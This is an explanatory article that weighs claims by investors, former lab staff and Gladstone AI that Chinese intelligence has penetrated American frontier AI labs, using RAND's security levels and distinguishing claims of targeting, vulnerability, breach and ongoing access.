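# Claims that Chinese intelligence has penetrated American frontier AI labs

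## What the claim says and what "penetrated" can mean

A handful of American companies, known as frontier labs, train the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since about 2024, some former lab employees, investors, government consultants and security commentators have argued that Chinese intelligence services already have secret, continuing access to these companies.

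The strongest statement in a published study comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025): "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", where CCP means the Chinese Communist Party. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government. They add in a footnote that other powers have probably penetrated the labs too, but they single out China because it has the engineers, the electricity and, for now, the chips to compete in AI.

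In counterintelligence, "penetrated" means that an intelligence service has continuing covert access to an organisation through a person or a system. The term can cover very different situations, from having one informant in a company's sales department to copying the company's code every night. It does not cover a single theft or a phishing email that someone deletes.

The word "all" also makes the claim harder to satisfy. If there were five labs, each with a 90% chance of having been penetrated by China, and those chances were independent, the chance that all five had been penetrated would be only about 59%. The chances are surely not independent, because the same services go after every lab and the labs share suppliers and hire each other's staff, so the real figure would be higher. Still, evidence about one company does not automatically apply to the other four.

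### What there is to steal

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), put the size of this file at terabytes for the leading models of the time. Someone who copies it avoids the cost of training, which outside estimates put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs chips to run the model and must know its architecture (the layout of the network), but may be able to infer that from the structure of the weights.

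The size of the weights file helps the defender, because terabytes leaving a data centre are easier to notice than a few pages of text. A company can also keep every copy on a small number of monitored servers, and most people who use the model at work never need to read the raw file. Not every lab had done this by May 2025, when Thiergart (2025) said in the conference talk *Security* that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

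Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, leak differently. They include new network designs, better ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training run, and tricks for running it faster. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that some of these take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences. It found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to take out of a lab. The attention mechanism central to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

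Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately. A stolen method is useless without chips, data and good engineers, but a company that has those can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that protecting methods was more urgent for this reason. He wrote that a copy of GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind it, whereas the methods might help as much as a computing cluster ten times larger. He also thought that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, although perhaps only a few dozen at a given lab needed the details of a given breakthrough.

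Source code falls in between. It sits on developers' machines and in shared repositories, and it is small enough to copy quickly, though copying it may leave a log entry. Training data is bulky, and much of it comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, so a lab has less exclusive control over it. Plans (which research directions a lab is backing, when it will release a model, where it will put its next data centre) are as easy to pass on as methods, and people who don't understand the code may know them. A foreign government could use them to anticipate what is coming. They could also help with sabotage, a risk that Thiergart attaches to stolen algorithmic secrets.

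Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, should be treated separately from penetration. It requires only the ability to query the model, so a company can distill a lab's models extensively without having a spy there. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based AI companies of distilling American models.

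### Who might be stealing it

China's main civilian intelligence service is the Ministry of State Security (MSS). According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, it oversees intelligence and the secret police, reports to the Communist Party's top political-legal body, and is headed by Chen Yixin. The armed forces have their own hackers and, since a 2024 reorganisation, a separate Cyberspace Force. Both the ministry and the military also buy from private contractors. In February 2024 an unknown leaker published internal files from one such firm, i-Soon, whose customers included the MSS, the police and the military.

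Talent programmes operate wholly or partly in the open. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered scientists abroad money and positions to bring their work to China. Joining one is not espionage, but the offer can give an employee a reason to take their employer's files. Companies and individuals may also act for themselves, such as a Chinese AI firm that wants a rival's methods or an engineer who hopes to found a start-up in Shanghai.

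Any of these could take the same file by the same route, and the lab's security team might find the same traces afterwards. Attribution, or establishing who did it and for whom, matters because it changes what the theft implies. If an engineer copies code to start a business, the Chinese state may never see it. If an MSS officer asked for the code, the engineer has a handler who will ask for more and may be running other sources in the same company. Only the second case is penetration. The two cases are harder to separate in China than in most countries, because a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, so what a company steals for itself can later end up with the state.

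American law does not settle what "penetrated" means either. Economic espionage is the crime of stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Prosecutors can win such a case without showing that an intelligence service recruited the thief or even knew of the theft in advance.

A case at OpenAI, which concerns Saudi Arabia and not China, shows that it can remain unclear whether an employee works for a foreign state even after an arrest. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at the company, whom prosecutors accuse of planting a listening device in its office. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as reporting that he faced no charge of foreign espionage and that the government had not said whether he was acting alone or for a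 state. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reports that the FBI was considering economic espionage charges out of concern that he meant to offer company secrets to Saudi Arabia. Intending to offer secrets would not by itself make him a Saudi agent.

### Five claims of rising strength

People who say that China is "inside" the labs may mean any of the following:

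1. Chinese actors target the labs.
2. The labs could not stop a determined state.
3. The labs have suffered at least one breach.
4. A Chinese service has a source or a foothold inside them now.
5. China sees essentially everything the labs do.

The Gladstone sentence is a version of claim 4, extended to every lab.

Targeting is the easiest claim to establish, because one phishing email or recruitment approach is enough if someone can trace it to China. Few people dispute this claim, and *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes former officials making it to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a group impersonated an Anthropic employee, but the group was after the logins of AI policy experts. The security firm Proofpoint called the group "China-aligned",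 a term that does not identify a ministry.

A lab's defences could be too weak to stop a determined state even if China had never tried to get in. The best evidence would be an audit, or a test in which hired attackers with state-level skills try to reach the weights. Without either, people argue by comparison. In December 2026, AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that hackers with suspected ties to China had got into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. If hackers can get into those networks, they could probably get into a young software company's too.

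Evidence of a breach must show that an outsider reached internal systems or that an insider took material out. To support a claim about China, it must also connect the breach to a Chinese actor. It also matters what the intruder reached. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. That counts as a breach, but reading staff messages does not give an intruder the model weights, and the hacker may not have been working for a government.

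Claim 4 is in the present tense, which makes it much harder to prove. Proving it would take an identified agent still working at a lab, malicious software still communicating with a server that investigators can tie to a Chinese service, or intelligence from inside that service. An old breach is not enough, because passwords change and employees leave. But the labs' silence is only weak evidence against the claim. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state operations they knew of had never become public.

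Most people who believe claims 3 and 4 infer them from the first two. The reasoning is reasonable. If a state mounts 20 independent operations, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. At 1% per operation, the chance is about 18%. The calculation also covers only getting in at least once. Still having access today requires that nobody has since discovered the breach and closed it.

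To support claim 5, the evidence would have to show that China had recent material from many separate teams, at several companies, soon after it was created. One well-placed spy would not be enough, unless a lab let that person see everything. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this kind of claim when he said, in a passage that Aschenbrenner quotes, that China gets "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Andreessen introduced this as "my own assumption", and it is best read as an assumption.

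Writers can easily move from one of these claims to another without noticing. The political scientist Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, opens by saying that Chinese services are "very likely targeting" American labs, which is claim 1. A few paragraphs later he writes that Chinese capabilities "probably already provide access" to critical intellectual property, including weights, which is at least claim 3 and probably claim 4. He relies on the Gladstone report for the later statement, so his essay is not independent evidence for it.

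### RAND's security levels

People discussing whether a lab could stop a state usually use a scale from RAND's 2024 study. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing a system that can probably withstand a given class of attacker. The budgets below are for one operation.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
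| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy openings | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

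RAND cautiously defines its top level, SL5, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. The insiders considered at SL3 are people like disgruntled employees, who have their own access and few other resources. An employee planted by a state is a harder problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this case at level 4, mainly by dividing research into sealed compartments so that no one person can collect all of it, but they concede that planted employees remain difficult to detect.

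RAND has extended the scale since 2024 without changing the definitions of the levels. In their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same five classes of attacker but rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and add a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights. A lab can have different levels on the two scales; their example is a company that aims for WSL4 and ISL2. Most writers still use plain "SL", usually to refer to the weights. A good SL rating is therefore weak evidence of how well a company protects a secret that an employee can recite from memory.

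No lab's security level is public. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. Attack Surface AI puts them broadly at SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at the labs does not reach SL5, but Thiergart co-leads that task force, so the two assessments are not independent. The companies' own targets are in a similar range. AI Lab Watch, which tracks their safety commitments, found that Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4, depending on what a model can do. If the SL3 estimates are about right, the labs cannot count on stopping an SL4-class attack, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 of those a year.

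## What former employees, executives and investors have said

Because the labs do not publish their security levels, outsiders rely heavily on people who have worked at these companies, run them or invested in the industry. A few had seen a lab's security firsthand. Others were making inferences without that knowledge, and several had a commercial interest or a quarrel with the company they were criticising.

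### Peter Thiel's questions to Google

In July 2019 the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data company Palantir, opened a conservative conference in Washington with an attack on Google. He objected that the company had let a Pentagon AI contract lapse while trying to get its search engine back into China. According to Fox Business' *Google denies Peter Thiel's allegation of 'treasonous' links to China*, he had three questions for Google: how many foreign intelligence agencies "have infiltrated your Manhattan Project for AI", whether its senior managers thought that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated them, and whether that was why they had made the "seemingly treasonous decision" to work with the Chinese military and not the American one. He said that the FBI and the CIA should ask these questions "in a not excessively gentle manner", according to Bloomberg's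 *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's ‘Seemingly Treasonous’ Acts*.

Thiel's questions insinuate claim 4, that a Chinese service is inside the company now. His evidence was Google's business decisions, which had more ordinary explanations. Thousands of Google employees had protested against the Pentagon contract, Project Maven, and China is an enormous market for a search engine. A spy who wanted to copy Google's research would also have had little reason to start a public dispute between the company and the Pentagon.

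Thiel elaborated two years later, at a seminar with the former secretary of state Mike Pompeo. In The Nixon Seminar's *Big Tech & China* (2021), he says that Google was working with Chinese universities and researchers, and that this amounted to working with the military because China fuses its civilian and military research. He also says that some Google insiders had told him they might as well give the technology away through the front door, since it "would get stolen anyway". This is second-hand testimony from people he did not name. They expected theft, but nobody in his account had found a spy, so it mostly supports claim 2, that the company could not keep a determined state out.

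Thiel had little first-hand knowledge. His venture fund had backed DeepMind, but Google had bought that lab in 2014, five years before the speech. He also had reasons to want Google in trouble. He sat on the board of Facebook, a major Google competitor, and Palantir sells software to the American military. He had given $1.25 million to support Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which helps explain how quickly the White House took up his accusation.

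Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that Google called the allegations baseless and questioned Thiel's motives. Google also made a narrower statement to the news agency AFP, "we do not work with the Chinese military", which answers Thiel's third question. A general denial is a weaker answer to the other two, because a company may not know that it has a spy.

On July 16 Trump tweeted that his administration would "take a look". Eight days later the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said on television that he and the president had done "diligence" and knew of no work by Google with the Chinese government that raised concerns (Hendel, 2019, *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*). The two men had met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that week and came away assured that the company did "very minimal" work in China, all of it on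 open-source projects.

Mnuchin was talking about what Google was knowingly doing with Beijing, and he seems to have relied at least partly on what Pichai told him. A company can refuse all dealings with the Chinese government and still have an MSS source in its research division, so his remarks don't show that Google was free of spies. Two days after Mnuchin's interview, Trump tweeted that there "may or may not be" national security concerns about Google and China, and that "If there is a problem, we will find out about it", as quoted in The Hill's *Trump hints at investigating Google’s China work over ‘national security concerns’* (2019). The official reaction therefore neither supports Thiel's suspicion nor disproves it.

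### Marc Andreessen's assumption

Andreessen's line about "nightly downloads" comes from a March 2024 post on X. He was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, about whether companies should be free to release their models' weights to the public. Khosla had asked whether anyone would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied that if AI was the new atomic bomb, the labs ought to have the security of a bomb programme, and that they plainly did not.

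He called what he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He wrote that getting in would be "trivially easy", for example by bribing the cleaners to stick USB devices into laptops. He said he assumed China had already fully penetrated all the American labs.

This assumption supports Andreessen's argument for open models. The case for restricting them is partly that China could use them. If China is already copying the closed models every night, the restriction only keeps open models from everyone else, and the case for releasing weights openly grows stronger the more complete the penetration is. Andreessen had ties to companies on that side of the debate. His venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in the French open-model developer Mistral, and he was a director of Meta, which was then releasing the weights of its Llama models.

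He may still be right, but he offered no evidence for going from "easy" to "already happening". He used the cleaners to illustrate how someone might do it, and didn't say that anyone had. Even a successful bribe would provide only what was on one laptop and whatever its owner's account could reach, which is far short of claim 5.

Aschenbrenner later quoted the same passage to argue for nearly the opposite policy, locking down the labs. People who believe the labs are penetrated may see little point in guarding the secrets if they think all of them are already gone, but will want them guarded as soon as possible if they think the important ones are still to come.

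### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Unlike Thiel and Andreessen, Aschenbrenner had worked inside a frontier lab. He was on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo on the company's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets.

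He described what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later the company had what he called a major security incident, which he did not specify. It prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members, who then "hassled leadership about security", apparently to leadership's annoyance. The human resources department gave him an official warning for going to the board, and he said an HR official told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

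OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The immediate cause was a different document, about preparedness, safety and security, that he had shared with some researchers outside the company. OpenAI said it contained sensitive information. Aschenbrenner replied that he had removed anything sensitive before sending it and that sharing documents this way was normal at the company. By his account, when he asked what the problem was, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, because the company had already said publicly that it wanted to solve the problem of controlling such systems within four years.

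He also said OpenAI told him explicitly that it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. Before he was fired, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress, the right level of security, government involvement and his team's loyalty to the company. He was one of the few employees who did not sign the letter demanding Sam Altman's return after the board removed him as chief executive in November 2023.

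OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but a month later a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. She said the company had dealt with the 2023 breach of an internal forum and told the board about it before he joined. If she was right, the incident a few weeks after his memo must have been a different one, and the public still doesn't know what happened or who was responsible.

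It is hard to tell which account of the dismissal is correct without the company's records, but either one would be weak evidence about Chinese spying. If OpenAI did punish him for the memo, its managers resented a complaint to the board, which they might have done whether or not there was a spy at the company. The dispute matters more for interpreting other employees' silence, because someone who has seen a colleague lose his job after a security complaint may keep quiet about a breach. In the same week as the interview, a group of current and former OpenAI staff called for stronger whistleblower protections and said that many of them feared retaliation.

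Aschenbrenner had his own motives, including a grievance against OpenAI. He also soon started an investment fund named after his essay, so he gained from being known for seeing things early. But the grievance can't explain why he thought the security was bad, because he wrote the memo months before OpenAI dismissed him. By his account, colleagues found the memo useful at the time.

### What Aschenbrenner argued from

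*Situational Awareness*, the essay series Leopold Aschenbrenner published the same week, makes the case at greater length. Much of that case concerns what spies could do. To show that China is trying (claim 1), he cites the FBI director's statement that China's hacking operation is bigger than that of "every major nation combined", and the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google, which he suspects is "just the tip of the iceberg".

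He spends more time on why the labs could not stop a determined state (claim 2). Intelligence services and other attackers have broken into phones using only the number, got inside a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no connection to outside networks, and stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He writes that the labs had "basically no background-checking", little separation between projects, and sensitive material on commercial cloud services that were easy to hack. A Chinese lab could also simply offer $100 million to hire someone who knows all the secrets.

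Aschenbrenner's best piece of evidence was Google DeepMind's rating of its own security. DeepMind had published a framework with a security scale from 0 to 4, which is different from RAND's, and put itself at level 0. Aschenbrenner thought that it probably had the best security of any lab. As he reads the scale, a lab would need about level 3 against North Korea, and at least level 4 to have a chance against a priority operation by one of the strongest states. He also reports the view of an unnamed security expert that China could probably still get the weights after a private crash programme, if it made them its top priority, and that bringing the chance down to single digits would take something like a government project.

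All this makes a strong case that the labs were vulnerable in 2024, but his claims about actual losses are mostly predictions. He wrote that "in the next 12-24 months, we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to China, a period that ended in June 2026. The prediction is hard to check, since someone can pass on a method in conversation without leaving a trace, and a Chinese lab that starts using it may have found it independently.

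Two other parts of the essay are hard to reconcile with the idea that China already had everything. He wrote that the Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning it had not grasped how much AGI would matter and so wasn't yet making its most extreme efforts, and he called this the saving grace. He also believed that the secrets could be defended. He compared the labs with quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could ruin the business in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He thought that labs could get most of the way to that standard by themselves, but would need government help against a full Chinese effort.

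Some passages suggest otherwise. He writes that the labs are "basically handing" their key secrets to China, and he quotes Andreessen's assumption without questioning it. But the leaks he describes are gossip at San Francisco parties, screens visible through office windows, and rumours about other labs' methods. Anyone in the city could pick up secrets in those ways, including a Chinese agent. They are evidence of carelessness, but not of a foreign informant on a lab's staff. His evidence therefore supports claims 1 and 2. The security incident at OpenAI might also support claim 3, that a lab has suffered a breach, but he did not connect it to China.

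### Dario Amodei on secrets that fit in a few lines

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, could presumably ask his security team what it had found, unlike an ordinary researcher. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that China was known for large-scale industrial espionage and that some of the industry's secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought that they "may be succeeding".

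He was confident about claim 1 and left claim 3 open. He described no theft from Anthropic or anyone else. His wording is compatible with either a suspected theft that he could not discuss or no evidence of theft at all. An executive in his position has reason not to admit to a breach, because it would frighten customers and investors. But stressing the Chinese threat helped his case for policies including tight controls on chip exports to China and more government help with lab security.

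Still, Amodei would have known far more than Andreessen about the state of at least one lab, and he said "may" where Andreessen said "fully". So the outsiders' greater certainty probably doesn't come from better information about the labs.

### Jacob Coxon's 90%

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could end in catastrophe. In October, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported him as saying he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at both companies. He apparently made the remark on the PBD Podcast, an American interview show. According to Mathrubhumi, he also said China was able to hack American AI companies and steal their information and technology.

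This is claim 4 for two named companies, and it deserves some weight because Coxon had worked at both. A researcher sees who has access to what, how carefully the company checks new staff, and whether anyone would notice an odd download. But spies hide from their colleagues too, and an ordinary researcher does not normally see counterintelligence files. Coxon's time at Anthropic was also short. Pearl (2026) reports in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that he left before any of his shares vested, which at most start-ups means within a year.

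But his lack of shares in Anthropic removes one motive for exaggerating. He told the news site Axios that he would not profit if his warnings raised the company's value. A claim about spies could still gain him an audience.

A figure of 90% sounds like near-certainty about something dramatic. It is less dramatic than it looks, because large companies give a spy many chances to get in. Imagine two companies with 3,000 employees each, and suppose that every employee has the same small, independent chance of being a Chinese source. For there to be a 90% chance that both companies have at least one, the chance per employee needs to be only about 1 in 1,000. That works out at three sources per company on average. (The staff numbers are invented, and real spies would not be spread so evenly.)

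I don't think a rate of 1 in 1,000 is absurd, but nobody has published a measurement of the true rate, and the chance that both companies have a source depends almost entirely on it. At 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to about 7%. Mathrubhumi reports that Coxon added that China is able to hack the companies. This is little help in estimating the rate, because it concerns how well the labs could resist an attack, and hackers don't need an employee on the inside. Coxon could also be right that both companies have spies even if those spies have given China no algorithmic secrets, since a source in the sales department would satisfy his claim.

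### The argument over who the labs hire

After OpenAI's Saudi engineer was arrested a week later, Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, repeated the argument on X that the industry should focus on hiring American citizens. Slashdot quotes Maguire as writing that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum openness and maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". His criticism is about weak defences, so it belongs with claim 2. The arrest itself is poor evidence for any claim about China, since the suspect was Saudi.

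Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had taken nearly the opposite position on foreign employees. In April 2026 she called them a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them. She said only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. Mulligan was speaking before the arrest, so she was not replying to Maguire or Luckey. Their policy of hiring only Americans would leave a lab with fewer foreign employees for the MSS to pressure, but the lab would lose many of the people who produce its secrets.

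| Speaker | Date | Claim | Basis | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | July 2019 | Asked whether Chinese intelligence had infiltrated Google (hints at claim 4) | Google's business decisions; later, remarks by unnamed Google insiders | Google called it baseless; Mnuchin reported no concerns about its work with China's government, then Trump reopened the question |
| Marc Andreessen | March 2024 | China has fully penetrated every US lab and copies everything nightly (claim 5) | His own assumption, from weak security | None known |
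| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Memo 2023; essay June 2024 | Labs cannot stop state theft and will soon leak key breakthroughs (claims 1 and 2) | Work at OpenAI; DeepMind's self-rating; past state hacking | OpenAI disputed his account of its security and denied that his concerns led to his departure |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | Spies are after algorithmic secrets and may be succeeding (claim 1, perhaps 3) | Position as Anthropic's chief executive; no incident described | None known |
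| Jacob Coxon | October 2026 | 90% sure that OpenAI and Anthropic both have Chinese spies (claim 4) | Work at both companies; China's capabilities | None known |
| Shaun Maguire | October 2026 | Silicon Valley is naive about foreign spying (claim 2) | General view of the industry, after a Saudi engineer's arrest | None known |

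## The Gladstone AI reports and their sources

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI, mostly collected other people's opinions, whereas Thiel, Andreessen and the former employees gave their own. Writers such as Arnold have since relied on what the Harrises published. The brothers have produced two easily confused reports that touch on spying at the labs. The State Department commissioned the first, and the second names no client.

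### The 2024 report for the State Department

Gladstone was a four-person firm when it won its State Department contract. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* says the firm was founded in 2021 and that it writes reports on AI safety and briefs officials about them. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that many officials at its early briefings agreed that AI was risky but thought another department should deal with it. In late 2021 the brothers found an office willing to take on the problem, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. In October 2022, after more briefings, the bureau asked for bids to write a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it covers. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

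*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is based on conversations over thirteen months with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, security specialists, and "formal and informal contacts" at the labs. Mark Beall was a former Defense Department official and Gladstone's chief executive at the time of the bid. The firm delivered the 247-page report in February 2024 and published it two weeks later.

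The report deals less with espionage than with the danger that someone will turn advanced AI into a weapon or that its developers will lose control of it. It recommends a new regulator, licences for frontier labs and a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model. It treats theft as one way dangerous models could spread. The executive summary warns that thieves could take models from poorly secured American labs and use them against the United States, but it does not mention China.

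The US government paid for this report, but a notice on the first page says that the contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the government. In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult, and pointed out that people in AI disagree about how urgent the risks are.

The brothers made stronger claims of theft over the following year. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* quotes the 2024 report as saying that many of the labs' own technical staff privately thought their security could not withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. According to the report, attempts to steal a model would probably succeed unless the government helped the labs, "if they have not already". This is claim 2, that the labs could not stop a determined state,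 and it leaves open whether anyone had succeeded. By June, Edouard Harris was telling The Washington Times that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis". In the April 2025 report, Harris and Harris write that lab insiders told them during the same 2022–24 investigation that nation-state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

The change may be innocent, since the brothers could have been more careful in a document for a government client, or have learned more later. But the page of the 2025 report with the strongest version of the claim links to the Washington Times article, where the person who says the thefts are routine is Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, rather than an insider.

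### The 2025 report and the White House

The second report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, examines what the United States would need if it launched a government-backed effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It takes no position on whether the country should do so. It focuses on what could ruin such a project, including sabotage, stolen research, an AI that its makers can't control, and a few people gaining too much power.

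Harris and Harris name no client or funder for this work, and their report has no State Department notice. The brothers told Perrigo that an unredacted copy had circulated inside the Trump White House in the weeks before publication. Their statement, reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, is the only known source for this. The White House did not reply when Perrigo asked about it, and Perrigo does not say who received the copy or whether anyone there had requested it.

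The research took twelve months and more than 100 interviews. The interviewees included lab researchers and executives, people who had run hacking operations for governments, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and companies that build data centres. In November 2024 the brothers also toured a data centre with former intelligence professionals and former members of America's most selective special forces units. The site was worth about $2 billion and held AI hardware belonging to a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud computing companies. One of the former soldiers thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months and possibly a year.

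This is some of the best evidence in the report, because experts were looking at a real building and the man in charge of protecting it was there to answer them, but it concerns sabotage rather than espionage. The brothers also watched a live demonstration of an attack that worked out a small AI model's architecture from its hardware's power use. That is closer to espionage, but it only shows that the method works.

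Much of the report is redacted, with asterisks replacing the text. The brothers randomised the number of asterisks so that readers couldn't guess the missing words from their length. Many of the redactions hide details of attacks, which is reasonable because instructions for disabling a $2 billion facility for $20,000 could help an attacker. Others hide the name of a lab and several lines after a mention of Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI. The redacted text could contain better evidence than the public has seen.

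### Where "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" comes from

The 2025 report became well known for saying in its executive summary that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. The summary gives no source for this claim, and the sentence's only footnote, which is about other powers, doesn't give one either.

The introduction repeats the claim, then quotes a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology. Speaking of one lab, whose name the report blacks out, he said that many lawmakers would want to "shut this all down" if they understood how compromised it "might be". The brothers explain in a footnote that he wanted to move the most sensitive research out of the companies, not to close them.

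Harris and Harris support their claim about "all" labs on page 34, in a section about personnel. They write that dozens of sources have told them lab security is not good enough. But they cite only one person, a former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence, as saying that all the labs were "almost certainly severely penetrated" by the Chinese Communist Party.

The same official added that legislators would push much harder for tighter controls if they fully understood how foreign nationals could compromise the labs. The former DIU executive said something very similar. The DIU is part of the Defense Department, so the two may be the same man, but the brothers don't say. If they are the same man, the quotations in the introduction and on page 34 come from a single witness.

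His opinion deserves some weight, because someone who has worked in counterintelligence may know of cases that never became public and may not be allowed to describe them. But the brothers do not say when he left government or whether he had seen evidence about any of these labs. He could have been reasoning from what Chinese services had done to other American companies. The words "almost certainly" suggest that he was inferring at least part of his claim, since an official who knew of a Chinese source in each lab would not need them. He might also have been hedging to protect classified information.

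After quoting him, the brothers go further, writing that "we should assume" the Chinese government knows all the algorithmic secrets of all the American labs and has passed them on to China's leading AI companies. This is claim 5, that China sees essentially everything, limited to algorithmic secrets. Their reason is that the secrets clearly aren't hard to steal, which is claim 2.

The assumption is sensible as a planning rule, but adopting it doesn't require any evidence of a theft. People who design secure systems often assume that an intruder is already inside, because wrongly assuming the opposite could do so much damage. A government planning a secret AI project might do the same. The brothers introduce their assumption with the words "In our assessment", which makes it easy to mistake for a finding.

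The brothers write in a footnote that they "have no specific information regarding which companies these would be", referring to the Chinese companies that supposedly received the secrets. They think the recipients likely include Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, and probably some smaller firms such as DeepSeek and 01.ai. Anyone who follows Chinese AI could have written this list, since these are among the industry's best-known companies. If the brothers had traced even one stolen method to a Chinese lab, they could presumably have named the company.

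The paragraph with the official's assessment and the footnote have no redactions. The White House copy may have had more evidence elsewhere, but its readers apparently saw the same explanation in this passage.

In the conclusion, the brothers write without hedging that China is "already spying on all our top labs". Elsewhere they are more careful, writing that China "may" know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. In the scenario that worries them most, China takes what it needs from a lab close to superintelligence and then sabotages it. This puts the decisive theft in the future, but it is compatible with penetration now, since a spy service that already had access could wait for something worth taking.

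### What the other witnesses knew

The report contains much other testimony, nearly all of it anonymous, and the sources had reasons not to be named. One former researcher told the brothers that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Jeremie Harris told TIME that many of the people who confided in the firm for its first report expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they went public.

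Because the sources are anonymous, it is more important to know how each one got their information. Some describe things they saw or dealt with themselves, some repeat what others told them, and some are guessing. The public also has to rely on the brothers to have reported each account accurately.

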